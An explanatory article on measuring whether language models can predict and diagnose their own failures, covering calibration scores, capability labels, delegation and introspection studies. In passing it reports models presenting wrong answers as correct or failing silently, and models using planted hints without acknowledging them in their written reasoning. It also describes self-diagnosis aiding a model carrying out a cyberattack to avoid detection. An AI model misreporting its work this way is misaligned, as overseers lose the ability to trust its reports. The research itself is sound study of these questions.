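# Can reinforcement-learned language models diagnose their own weaknesses, and how is that ability measured?

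## What counts as a model diagnosing its own weaknesses?

A language model diagnoses its own weaknesses when it correctly states which tasks it will fail, what kinds of error it makes, or why it made a particular error. This self-diagnosis is narrower than self-assessment, which includes any statement by a model about how well it will do or has done, whether true or false. Much of the current research concerns models trained by reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards a model for what it produces. RL suits mathematics and programming, where software can check the result.

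In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) had models choose, before solving a problem, between SELF-SOLVE (attempt it) and DELEGATE (send it to a stronger system). For example, a model might choose SELF-SOLVE for a problem from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong secondary-school students, and then get the answer wrong. The study tested models from six families, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1, on 490 problems ranging from school arithmetic to contest questions. In a separate run, the models attempted all 490. Every model chose SELF-SOLVE more often than it answered correctly. This shows that the models overestimated their ability, but little more, because it compares only totals. A model could choose SELF-SOLVE exactly as often as it succeeds and still pick the wrong problems.

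### Four tasks

A model that mistakenly chooses SELF-SOLVE has failed to predict whether it will succeed. Predicting success is the least demanding of the four self-diagnosis tasks, and the model needs only the problem to do it. Researchers record the prediction either as a choice, as Yang and colleagues did, or as pre-answer confidence, which is the probability of success the model states before answering.

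In the next task, the model judges its finished answer by stating how likely it is to be correct, which is its post-answer confidence. Having the solution to work from does not reliably help, even though an algebra mistake may be in plain sight. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, cite two earlier studies in which many models were more overconfident after answering than before. Several of the models they tested also grew more overconfident as they worked through long programming tasks. The four tasks are therefore ordered by how much a statement has to get right, and each one is not necessarily harder for a given model than the last.

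Naming a recurring kind of error requires a model to generalise over many attempts. "I drop minus signs when I expand brackets" is a claim about hundreds of solutions, and the model may have to make it with none of them in the prompt. Researchers can look for such patterns by searching a model's outputs. *Where RL Breaks* (2026) searched the training outputs of several models for five-word sequences that predict failure. For the stronger models, these included particular operations, such as converting a matrix to reduced row echelon form or applying Coulomb's law. To diagnose itself at this level, a model would have to produce a comparable list without the search. Earlier work gives limited grounds for expecting this. According to *Introspection Adapters* (2026), models fine-tuned to show a particular behaviour can sometimes describe it, but unreliably.

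Explaining the cause of an error is the most demanding kind of diagnosis, because a causal claim implies what would have happened otherwise. If a model attributes its wrong answer to a misread condition, it should answer correctly once it reads the condition correctly, and someone has to test whether it does. A fluent explanation can't replace that test. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a book on models that act through tools, describes experiments in which researchers planted hints about the answer in the prompt. The models used the hints, but only a minority of their written reasoning acknowledged this.

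### P(True) and P(IK)

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) is an early and influential paper that separates judging an answer from predicting success. It defines a probability for each. P(True) is the probability a model assigns to a specific answer being correct. To measure it, the researchers sampled an answer, placed it back under the question as a proposed answer, offered the options "True" and "False", and recorded the probability the model gave to "True". P(IK), short for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, without reference to any particular answer.

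Models needed extra training to predict P(IK), the probability that they know the answer to a question. The researchers sampled 30 answers to each of a large set of trivia questions. If 20 were right and 10 wrong, the question entered the training set 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know", and an additional output on the model learned to predict the label. Later work uses the same repeated sampling to produce "capability labels", which mark whether a given model can solve a given problem. After training, P(IK) responded sensibly to context. When a model with 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) was asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, its P(IK) was 18%. Adding a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame to the prompt raised it to 78%. On kinds of task absent from the training set, P(IK) often matched actual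 success rates poorly.

P(True) concerns facts about the world, such as whether Washington was the first president, which do not depend on who proposed the answer. The models also had no explicit way to tell their own text from text that somebody else had supplied. P(IK) concerns the model itself, since different models can answer different questions. But Kadavath and colleagues noted that training a model to predict P(IK) might teach it how hard a question is in general, which would produce good scores without any knowledge specific to the model. As a partial test, they took two models of the same size and design but trained on different text, and looked at the trivia questions that only one of them answered correctly. Each model's average P(IK) was about six percentage points higher on the questions only it could answer than on those only the other could, so there was a small model-specific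 signal.

### How training works

Kadavath and colleagues worked almost entirely with pretrained models. In pretraining, developers adjust a network's parameters over hundreds of billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) so that it gives high probability to whichever token comes next. Kadavath and colleagues describe this as a form of human imitation. The training objective doesn't refer to the model's own abilities, and text that describes a type of problem as hard reflects what people found hard.

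Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues the imitation on a smaller, chosen set of examples. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) fine-tuned its mathematical model on 776,000 problems with worked solutions. For each problem, SFT raises the probability of each token in the given solution, whether or not the model would have arrived at that solution itself.

Reinforcement learning (RL) starts instead from the model's own attempts. In RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic checker sets the reward for each output. In the version described in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), an answer earns 1 if the checker finds it equivalent to the reference answer and 0 otherwise. Much of the work on self-diagnosis combines RLVR with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* that scores each answer relative to the others sampled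 for the same prompt.

One GRPO step runs as follows. The model samples a group of answers to a single problem. The DeepSeekMath team sampled 64; suppose here that there are eight, and that the checker accepts two of them. The rewards are then two ones and six zeros, with an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. From these GRPO computes an "advantage" for each answer:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

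Each correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets about −0.58. Every token in an answer carries the same advantage. The update makes the tokens in correct answers more probable and those in wrong answers less probable. A clipping rule limits how much any one update can gain from changing the probabilities, and many versions add a penalty for drifting away from a reference model. If all eight answers had been wrong, or all eight right, every reward would have equalled the average, so every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from comparing them.

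SFT can push a model towards solutions, or statements about itself, that somebody else wrote, whereas GRPO can only reweight what the model already produces at least sometimes.

### A side effect, or the thing rewarded?

Discussions of RL and self-knowledge often conflate two questions. One is whether RL for task success changes self-diagnosis as a side effect. In the worked example, the reward depends only on the final answer, so any change in the model's descriptions of itself is unrewarded.

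Reinforcement learning could plausibly make a model less likely to admit failure. Every token in an answer shares the same advantage, and admissions of failure appear mostly in failed answers, so they can lose probability along with the faulty arithmetic around them. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, found that credit assignment disfavored failure reports in all 517 relevant groups they examined. But the results of training were much less regular than this would suggest. They trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, which SFT had first taught to report failures, 20 times on an arithmetic puzzle, with a reward for solving it and none for honesty. The share of puzzles solved ended between 34% and 49%. The share of failures the model acknowledged ended between 26% and 90%, with ten runs above the starting model and ten below. This was a small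 model, and in a larger one the solve rate varied more as well, but the results are still a reason to be wary of drawing conclusions about side effects from a single trained model.

Kadavath and colleagues had briefly studied a related case, models trained with RL from human feedback, where human preferences shape the reward. The models' probabilities seemed badly miscalibrated, but a single adjustment to temperature, a setting that flattens or sharpens all the output probabilities, largely corrected them on three evaluations. This suggests the training had distorted how extreme the probabilities were more than how well they separated right answers from wrong ones.

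The other question is whether RL can train self-diagnosis directly, with a reward for accurate self-assessment. Yang and colleagues did this for the choice between SELF-SOLVE and DELEGATE. They let the initial model attempt each problem five times to obtain a capability label, then gave each decision a reward of +1 if it matched the label and −1 if it did not. The reward did not depend on any solution. The algorithm was again GRPO, which is one reason the two questions are easy to confuse, but success at this kind of training would not show what a reward for correct answers does. The model also uses the same parameters to solve problems and to assess itself, so training it on self-assessment may change which problems it can solve, and the labels may go out of date during training.

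### Self-correction and introspection

Diagnosing an error means identifying it, while self-correction means replacing it with something right. A model may do better on a second attempt without identifying what was wrong with the first, or it may flag a mistake and then fail to repair it. *Where RL Breaks* reports a measurement relevant to the second case, from OLMo2-1B, a small open model trained with RL on school word problems. Late in training, about 7% of outputs contained one of a set of phrases such as "there's a mistake" or "Let's recheck". Those outputs reached the right answer 24% of the time, compared with 44% for the rest. Part of the gap could arise because such phrases are presumably more common on harder problems. However, after further training on text retrieved with these phrases, the model used them more often and succeeded more often after using them, which suggests a weakness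 in what it had previously written after them. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, a review by Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), cites similar findings by other groups that models often fail to fix their own reasoning without outside feedback and can make it worse, and that they can fail even when told where the error is.

Introspection is a stricter notion than self-diagnosis in that it concerns how a model arrives at a statement. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) sets four criteria for a model's description of its internal state to count as introspective. The description must be accurate. It must also be grounded, meaning that it would have been different if the state had been different. The state must influence the description internally, not through text the model has already written. Finally, the model must internally represent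 the fact that it is in that state, so that the description is not just a direct effect of the state. Lindsey does not demonstrate this last criterion directly and considers that an important limitation. Researchers still use these criteria, as in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), but the definition is not settled. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), Comsa and Shanahan require only a suitable causal connection between state and report. Critics cited in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) also require privileged access, meaning that the model can use information about itself that an outside observer cannot.

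A model can assess itself correctly without any of this. Lindsey gives the example of a model that accurately describes itself as a transformer, the standard design for language models, because it was trained to, without inspecting its own architecture. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026) credits Morris and Plunkett with the general point that a report on an internal state can be accurate without depending on that state. In the mathematical case, a model could correctly answer DELEGATE for several ordinary reasons. It may have learned from human writing that olympiad geometry is hard, or from labels which sorts of problem it tends to miss. After an attempt, it may rely on signs of confusion in its written working, as any reader could.

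How a model arrives at its self-assessment may not matter to a user who only wants to know whether to trust its current answer. It matters more when the model changes, because a self-assessment based on a topic's reputation for difficulty would presumably stay the same even after further training changed what the model can do.

### Why the ability matters

Delegation is the most immediate use of self-diagnosis. Yang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to choose between SELF-SOLVE and DELEGATE, and connected it to a much larger model from the same family. The small model alone answered 69% of the test problems correctly, and the large one 86%. When the small model chose which problems to hand over, it delegated 73 of the 490, and the two together answered 80% correctly. Handing over the same number at random gave 72%.

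Self-assessment can also guide the choice of training data, since a model may benefit from practising problems it cannot yet solve. Yang and colleagues selected medical exam questions that their trained models were likely to delegate, removed those with extreme training loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts the given answer), and fine-tuned on the rest. The 4-billion-parameter model reached 57% accuracy after training on 5% of the pool selected this way, compared with 48% after training on the whole pool. A 1.7-billion-parameter model gained very little over random selection. Because the selection also filtered questions by loss, the larger model's gain cannot be attributed to self-assessment alone.

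For oversight, the concern is unreported failures. When the models studied by Feng and colleagues did not admit a failed attempt, they either stopped without comment or presented the wrong answer as correct. These false claims of success made up between 9% and 28% of failures across the 20 runs, yet the runs would have scored about the same on an evaluation that measured only the solve rate. Feng and colleagues could not tell whether a silent model had failed to recognise its error or had recognised it without saying so.

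But better self-diagnosis can also make a model more dangerous. Barkan and colleagues give the example of a model instructed to carry out a cyberattack. A failed step can lead to detection, so the model is more useful to the attacker if it can predict which steps will fail and avoid them.

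## How is a self-assessment scored against actual results?

A self-assessment is a model's prediction of its own results, so scoring it requires a record of those results. A mathematics problem has the same reference answer for every model, but whether a model solves it depends on the model. Researchers therefore have to run the model on the problem, usually several times, and compare the outcome with its prediction.

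### Building the record

Yang and colleagues score a model's choice between SELF-SOLVE and DELEGATE against a capability label, which they derive from separate attempts at the same problem. They give the model the problem as an ordinary task and sample K answers. An automatic check grades each answer against the reference answer or, for programming problems, by running the code on a set of tests. A fixed rule then turns the K grades into a label of "can solve" or "cannot solve", and the choice counts as correct if it matches the label.

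Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, use the same separation for a wider range of predictions, such as whether changing the prompt would change the model's answer. Their self-assessment prompt asks the model to reflect on its own tendencies. They omit this instruction when sampling the ordinary answers, so that those answers show how the model normally behaves.

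The wording of the prompts had little effect on the score. When Zeng and colleagues tried three alternative versions on six models, the average score changed by at most 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Unreadable replies are a bigger problem. Zeng and colleagues give them the worst possible score so that a model cannot gain by refusing to answer. But models without instruction tuning often fail to produce the required format, which is part of why they score below their tuned versions, so Zeng and colleagues do not treat that gap as a clean measure of self-knowledge.

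### What "can solve" means

Suppose a model gets a problem right once in every five attempts. Whether it "can solve" the problem depends on the number of attempts and on the rule for combining them. If p is the chance of success on one attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K

If a model has probability p = 0.2 of solving a problem on each attempt, the chance that at least one of K = 5 attempts succeeds is about 0.67. With 32 attempts, the chance is over 0.99, although the model is no better at the problem. Yang and colleagues therefore treat K as part of the definition of capability, not only as a way to reduce noise. The following table gives the chance that a problem is labeled "can solve" under four rules.

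| Chance of success on one attempt | One attempt, correct | Any of 5 correct | At least 3 of 5 correct | All 5 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.33 |

Yang and colleagues use the any-correct rule for mathematics, where a model is unlikely to guess an exact answer. Their science questions are multiple choice with about ten options, so a model that guesses at random has a one in ten chance on each attempt. It would get credit for 41% of the questions under the any-correct rule, as the top row shows. For these questions, they therefore require at least three correct answers out of five, which reduces that share to about 1%, and they shuffle the options between attempts.

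The any-correct rule is a poor fit for a user who sees only one answer. A model that chooses SELF-SOLVE on a problem with p = 0.2 will usually match its label, but will then usually give the user a wrong answer. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, and in a later experiment that routes problems between two models, they replace the label with each model's average success rate. They also vary K and the number of correct answers required, and their trained models score about as well under each version.

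A yes-or-no label also doesn't show how close the case was. In one example from Zeng and colleagues, a word problem asks for the combined weight of two people, which is 623 pounds. The researchers added a false note that would make the total 622. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 all predicted that the note would make no difference. Over ten samples, it changed Gemini's usual answer ten times, GPT-5.5's nine times and Claude's three times. Under a majority rule, the prediction is wrong for Gemini and GPT-5.5 but right for Claude, even though the note sometimes changed Claude's answer too.

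### How sampling noise limits the score

A label based on five attempts can change when the researchers repeat the procedure on the same model. If a problem has probability π of being labelled "can solve", two repetitions disagree with probability 2π(1 − π). For the problem with p = 0.2 under the any-correct rule, π is 0.67, so the labels would disagree 44% of the time. The average disagreement rate over a test set is much lower, because models solve many problems nearly always or almost never. Yang and colleagues estimated from 32 attempts at each problem that two any-correct labels from an unchanged model would disagree on 5.4% of problems, averaged over their mathematics and programming tests.

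This limits how well any self-assessment can score. Even a predictor that was given the exact value of p for every problem and always chose the more likely label would be wrong on between 2.7% and 5.4% of these problems, because its error rate on each problem is at least half the disagreement rate and at most equal to it. The same noise affects comparisons over time, so a change in fewer than about 5% of labels after training is not evidence that the model's abilities have changed.

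Stated probabilities have a similar limit. If a model has a 0.2 chance of solving a problem and states 0.2, its expected squared error against the result of one attempt is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Scoring the stated probability against the success rate over several attempts reduces this error. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, show that the success rate in a group of G sampled answers is an unbiased estimate of the model's true chance of success, and that its variance is proportional to 1/G. With eight attempts, the unavoidable error in this example falls to 0.16 / 8 = 0.02.

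### Three ways to state confidence

Most of the common scores can be worked out by hand for a small example. Suppose that a model attempts 100 problems once each and solves 60, and consider three rules for the confidence it states:

- Rule A gives 0.9 on every problem.
- Rule B gives 0.6 on every problem.
- Rule C gives 0.9 on 50 problems, of which the model solves 45, and 0.3 on the other 50, of which it solves 15.

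**Overconfidence** is the simplest score, and the one Barkan and colleagues use to show how far models overestimate themselves:

overconfidence = mean stated probability − actual success rate

Rule A has an overconfidence of 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. Rules B and C both have an overconfidence of zero, since the probabilities under Rule C also average 0.6. But errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Suppose the model assigned Rule C's two probabilities at random, and solved 30 of the 50 problems given each one. The average would still be 0.6 and the overconfidence still zero, although every 0.9 would be too high by 0.3 and every 0.3 too low by the same amount.

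**Expected calibration error** (ECE) avoids this by sorting the predictions into bins of similar confidence and checking each bin separately:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of predictions in the bin) × |success rate in the bin − mean confidence in the bin|

The real Rule C has an ECE of zero, because the model solves 90% of the problems where it states 0.9 and 30% of those where it states 0.3. The random version of Rule C has an ECE of 0.3. Rule A also has an ECE of 0.3, and Rule B has an ECE of zero. These results depend on how the probabilities are binned. With a single bin from 0 to 1, even the random version would have an ECE of zero.

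**Positive calibration error** (PCE) uses the same sum but includes only bins where confidence exceeds the success rate, so it measures only overconfidence. It is 0.3 for Rule A and 0.15 for the random version of Rule C. Ma and colleagues report it alongside ECE because ECE can fall during training just from the model getting more answers right. PCE only partly solves this problem. If the model using Rule A improved until it solved 80 problems, both errors would fall to 0.1, even though it would still state 0.9 confidence for every problem.

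Rule B scores zero on all three measures. It is perfectly calibrated but has no diagnostic value. Someone who wanted to send the model's 40 failures to a stronger system could learn from Rule B how many there were, but not which ones.

**The Brier score** penalises both kinds of fault. It is the average squared distance between the stated probability and the result, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0:

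Brier score = mean of (stated probability − result)²

A lower score is better. Rule A has an error of 0.1 on each of 60 successes and 0.9 on each of 40 failures. Squaring and averaging these errors gives (60 × 0.01 + 40 × 0.81) / 100 = 0.33. Rule B scores (60 × 0.16 + 40 × 0.36) / 100 = 0.24. Rule C's prediction is 0.9 for 45 successes and 5 failures, and 0.3 for 15 successes and 35 failures, so it scores (45 × 0.01 + 5 × 0.81 + 15 × 0.49 + 35 × 0.09) / 100 = 0.15.

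Rule B's score of 0.24 is the variance of the results. Rule A's score is 0.3² = 0.09 higher because its predictions are 0.3 too high throughout. Rule C's score is 0.09 lower than Rule B's because it separates the problems into two groups whose success rates each differ from the average by 0.3. Because the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, a model gets the best expected score by stating its true chance of success. This makes the Brier score a natural candidate for a training reward.

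**AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination and ignores calibration. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half:

AUROC = P(success has higher confidence than failure) + ½ × P(tie)

Rules A and B produce only ties, so both score 0.5, the same as chance. Rule C has 60 × 40 = 2,400 pairs of one success and one failure. The success has the higher confidence in 45 × 35 = 1,575 of them, and another 750 are tied, 225 at 0.9 and 525 at 0.3. Ties count half, so AUROC is (1,575 + 375) / 2,400, or about 0.81.

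Only the order of the probabilities matters for AUROC. If Rule C gave 0.99 and 0.98 instead of 0.9 and 0.3, its AUROC would be the same, but it would overestimate the success rate by almost 0.39. A model can therefore be badly overconfident and still distinguish quite well between what it can and cannot solve. AUROC also depends on the problems. If the model had exactly a 0.6 chance of solving each one, Rule B's probability would be correct on every problem, and no rule could be expected to score above 0.5.

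**Macro F1** is for choices such as SELF-SOLVE and DELEGATE. For each option, precision is the share of problems given that choice for which it was right, and recall is the share of problems needing that choice that received it. Then

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

and macro F1 is the average of the F1 for SELF-SOLVE and the F1 for DELEGATE. Suppose the model chooses SELF-SOLVE whenever its confidence is above 0.5, and that the result of the single attempt serves as the label. Under Rules A and B it never delegates, so F1 is 0.75 for SELF-SOLVE and zero for DELEGATE, and macro F1 is about 0.38. Under Rule C the two values are 0.82 and 0.78, and macro F1 is 0.80.

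| Score | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Positive calibration error | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| Macro F1 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.80 |

Unlike AUROC, macro F1 has no fixed value for chance. For one 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics, Yang and colleagues calculated that always choosing SELF-SOLVE would score 0.43, always choosing DELEGATE 0.20, and choosing at random at a suitable rate 0.47. They also report a capability discrimination score, the difference in success rates between the two groups divided by its standard error. Rule C would score about 7.7, but with ten times as many problems and the same success rates it would score over 24, so researchers can't use this score to compare ability across test sets of different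 sizes.

### Comparison with a base rate

High raw scores can be easy to get. Zeng and colleagues give the example of a model whose answer changes in only 5% of cases when somebody edits the prompt. The model could always predict "no change" and be right 95% of the time without considering the edits. Prediction is much harder for a model whose answer changes in half of cases, so the two models' raw scores are not comparable.

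Zeng and colleagues therefore compare each model with a base-rate predictor, which knows how often each result occurs for that model and nothing about the individual case. For yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, it always gives the most common answer. For numerical questions, it always gives the average. The skill score is the difference:

skill = model's score − score of the best base-rate predictor

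For probabilities, Zeng and colleagues use one minus the squared error as the score, so higher is better. In the worked example, Rule B scores 0.76. It is the base-rate predictor, so its skill is zero. Rule A has a skill of −0.09 and Rule C has a skill of +0.09.

The subtraction matters because a poor prediction can still get a fairly high raw score. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 predicted a 0.6 chance of answering a multiple-choice question correctly, but it gave the same wrong answer in all five samples. Its success rate was zero, so its raw score was 1 − 0.6² = 0.64.

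Positive skill means that the model's predictions contain some information about individual cases, but predictions with negative skill can contain it too. The version of Rule C that gives 0.99 and 0.98 has a skill of about −0.15, although it ranks the problems exactly as well as the original. Skill in stated probabilities depends on both calibration and discrimination, so it is best read together with AUROC.

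The highest possible skill also varies. A perfect prediction scores 1, so skill cannot exceed 1 minus the base-rate score. That limit is 0.24 in the worked example and only 0.05 where the base-rate predictor is right 95% of the time. The best of the 18 models that Zeng and colleagues tested had an average skill of +0.147. They compare this with a ceiling of +1, but a model could reach +1 only on tasks where the base-rate predictor scores zero. Two of the nine tasks, predicting a whole output and writing an edit that changes the answer, have a baseline of zero by definition because they ask for free text. These two tasks contribute much of the positive total, so +0.147 is hard to interpret without the results for each task.

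Beating the base rate is fairly weak evidence of self-knowledge. If the two groups of problems in Rule C were school arithmetic and contest problems, a model could reach the same AUROC of 0.81 just by telling them apart. Ruling this out requires other comparisons, including measures of metacognitive efficiency, which relate the quality of a model's confidence to its skill at the task.

### Reports and measurements

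The formulas work for any number between 0 and 1, wherever it comes from, but only some of these numbers are the model's statements about itself.

A self-assessment is a probability or choice that the model itself writes. In the other methods, researchers measure the model, which may be unable to report the result.

**Token probabilities** come from the process of generating an answer. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and researchers can multiply the probabilities of the tokens it actually produced:

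sequence probability = P(token 1) × P(token 2 given token 1) × …

Ma and colleagues use the product of the token probabilities as their token-based measure of confidence. This product shrinks as answers get longer. If every token in a 500-token solution has a probability of 0.99, the product is below 0.01. Yang and colleagues instead use either the geometric mean, which would be 0.99 here, or the probability of the least likely token. All three measure how likely the model was to write those particular words, which is only indirectly related to whether the answer is right.

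P(True) is harder to classify, because researchers record the probability the model assigns to the word "True" rather than the word it writes. In effect, they measure how much more likely the model is to give one report than another.

**Agreement among samples** requires several answers to the same problem. If five samples give the answers 12, 12, 12, 15 and 9, the confidence is 0.6 because three of the five agree. Semantic entropy uses the whole spread of answers. Yang and colleagues group identical final answers, calculate the entropy H of the group sizes, and define confidence as 1 − H / log K, where K is the number of samples. This gives about 0.41 for these five. Agreement is misleading when a model repeats a wrong answer, as Claude Opus 4.7 did in all five samples in the case above. Agreement would have given a confidence of 1 there, while the model's stated confidence was 0.6.

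A **probe** is a small classifier that researchers train to predict the capability label from the model's activations, the internal values the model computes while processing the question alone. The model is left unchanged. If the probe predicts accurately, the activations contain information about whether the model will succeed. This does not show that the model can use that information or put it into words, since researchers supplied the labels that the probe learned from.

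Yang and colleagues compared these methods on mathematics problems, using a 4-billion-parameter model that had not been trained to assess itself. They used separate questions to choose a cut-off for each confidence measure, then calculated macro F1. The figure for the probe comes from a separate comparison on the same test problems.

| Method | When it applies | Report or measurement | Macro F1 |
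|---|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | With an answer | Report | 0.59 |
| P(True) | After an answer | Measurement of a possible report | 0.59 |
| Token probabilities (geometric mean) | After an answer | Measurement | 0.76 |
| Agreement among 5 samples | After five answers | Measurement | 0.78 |
| Probe on activations | Before an answer | Measurement | 0.71 |

The measurements scored well above the model's stated probabilities, which suggests that researchers can extract information about likely failure that an untrained model does not report. However, the comparison puts the stated probabilities at some disadvantage, because the model had at most 128 tokens to give both an answer and its confidence, while the labels came from full solutions of up to 4,096 tokens. The stated probabilities may therefore apply to a quick guess instead of the solution the model would have written with more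 tokens.

A good score from agreement or a probe is at most indirect evidence that a model can diagnose itself, because the researchers are doing the diagnosing. A user deciding whether to trust an answer may still be best served by the most accurate method, whatever its source.

### When a pre-answer estimate comes after an answer

Many recent models generate a long chain of reasoning, often hidden from the user, before they reply. This makes pre-answer confidence harder to measure, because a model asked how likely it is to solve a short problem can solve it in the hidden reasoning and then state a probability. Researchers would record a prediction made before the attempt, but the model would be judging an answer it already had.

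To prevent this, Barkan and colleagues set the reasoning budget to zero for every reasoning model in their single-step programming tests. They allowed reasoning only on longer tasks that require many separate actions, such as running code and reading files. Their single-step results therefore may not hold for the same models when reasoning is turned on.

Visible reasoning raises a milder version of this concern, because the prompt that Yang and colleagues use asks for an explanation before the choice and does not forbid the model from working on the question there. The choice typically appeared between 81 and 384 tokens into the reply, depending on the model and the subject. When they asked for the choice first, macro F1 stayed at 0.80 for a 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics. In two tests on science questions, it fell from 0.67 to 0.62 and from 0.65 to 0.61. Some of that drop may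 be due to the unfamiliar order, since these models had learned to write the explanation first. Most of their ability to choose correctly evidently did not depend on working through the question in writing.

Zeng and colleagues, by contrast, left reasoning on in their main comparison for models that support it, typically with a budget of 4,096 tokens. On mathematics problems, their standard prompt for predicting accuracy also includes the correct answer, so a model could solve the problem and check its answer before stating a probability. This suits their aim of measuring whether models predict their behaviour correctly by any means, but their scores are not comparable with Barkan and colleagues' estimates. Turning reasoning on raised average skill for some model families and lowered it for others.

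## How well do current models predict their own failures?

Without special training, released models usually overestimate their chance of success, but their estimates still partly predict which tasks they will fail. The most detailed evidence comes from Barkan and colleagues (ICLR 2026), who ran three coding experiments on models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families. The newest models they tested were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from late 2025.

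### Confidence before a coding task

The first experiment used the 1,140 Python tasks in BigCodeBench, a benchmark that checks code by running tests on it. The model read each task, was instructed not to solve it, and stated the chance that a single attempt would succeed. The prompt included a warning that failing a task the model had claimed it could solve would be "a very costly mistake", but did not mention overconfidence. The model attempted each task in a separate run.

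Every model predicted a higher success rate than it achieved. Bad luck can't explain this, since luck should roughly even out over 1,140 tasks. Most models had an AUROC above 0.5, so they gave somewhat higher probabilities to the tasks they went on to solve. Barkan and colleagues also ordered the models in each family by average score on four capability benchmarks. Among Claude models, overconfidence fell with each step up in capability and AUROC tended to rise. Llama and GPT models showed no trend in either. Even so, most Claude models had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models, so the rise started from a low level.

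Barkan and colleagues had no human results for these tasks, but they cite a study by Cash and colleagues on trivia and the interpretation of drawings. In that study, models distinguished their successes from their failures about as well as people or better, and the AUROC values were similar to those on the coding tasks. Weak discrimination is therefore not obviously peculiar to language models.

### Choosing which contracts to accept

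In the second experiment, the model received nine offers of work, one after another. Each paid $1 for a correct solution and charged $1 for a wrong one. The model stated its chance of success, then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the code and learned the result. If it declined, it lost nothing but did not learn whether it would have succeeded. Earlier offers, decisions and results stayed in the prompt.

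Barkan and colleagues drew the contracts from 271 tasks that all the models in their original line-up had solved and 193 that all of them had failed. Nine contracts of two kinds can come in 2⁹ = 512 different orders, and the researchers used each order once. They replaced some tasks for GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later. Half the contracts were therefore solvable, and the expected profit on each one was

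expected profit = ½ × (share of solvable contracts accepted − share of unsolvable contracts accepted)

A model that accepts everything, or nothing, makes zero on average. Perfect foresight would earn $0.50 per contract.

GPT-4.1 accepted about as many contracts at the end of a sequence as at the beginning, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 had cut its acceptance rate to roughly half by the fifth contract, and its profit rose. Yet its AUROC did not improve, while GPT-4.1's improved slightly. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also became much more profitable with only small gains in AUROC.

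A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model is offered 100 contracts, each of which earns $1 if it succeeds and loses $1 if it fails. It estimates a 95% chance of success on each of 45 contracts, of which it can solve 30, and 75% on each of the other 55, of which it can solve 20. It accepts any contract above 70%, so it takes all 100 and breaks even. After some failures, it lowers every estimate by ten points. The second group is now at 65%, so the model accepts only the first group, earning $30 and losing $15, for a net gain of $15.

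AUROC is 0.65 before and after, because the estimates are still in the same order. The average estimate has fallen only from 84% to 74%, which is far too high for a model that can solve half the contracts, but the acceptance rate has dropped from 100% to 45%. The original estimates already contained information about which contracts were riskier, but the model did not use it when it accepted every contract.

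The real models followed this pattern to different degrees. Their average estimates of success stayed above 50% throughout, even though half the contracts were too hard for them. Several smaller models became worse at distinguishing the contracts they could complete from those they couldn't. More capable models tended to learn better from experience, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model.

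The instructions may account for part of the learning. They stated that accepting a contract and failing it "indicates that you were overconfident", and that the model should be more judicious in future. A model could become more cautious by following this advice without learning anything about its abilities. GPT-4.1 had the same instructions and barely changed, so the advice was not enough on its own. The choice of tasks also made it easier than usual to tell solvable contracts from unsolvable ones. Either all the original models could solve a contract or none could, so a model could have relied on a general sense of difficulty.

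### Are the decisions or the estimates at fault?

A model could lose money because it misjudges its chances, or because it judges them well and then ignores its own judgement. To separate these explanations, Barkan and colleagues checked whether each model consistently accepted contracts when its stated probability was above a cut-off, which could vary with the money the model had made so far. This rule correctly predicted nearly all of every model's decisions.

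They then worked out how much each model appeared to value money. At the cut-off, a rational agent is indifferent between accepting and declining, so

p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w)

where p is the cut-off, w is current wealth and u is the value, or utility, of having that much. In the example above p is 0.7. If zero dollars has a value of 0 and one dollar a value of 1, then losing a dollar has a value of about −2.3. The model behaves as if a loss matters more than twice as much as a gain of the same size. All the real models were averse to risk in this way at every level of wealth, though most were less so once they had lost more than about two dollars.

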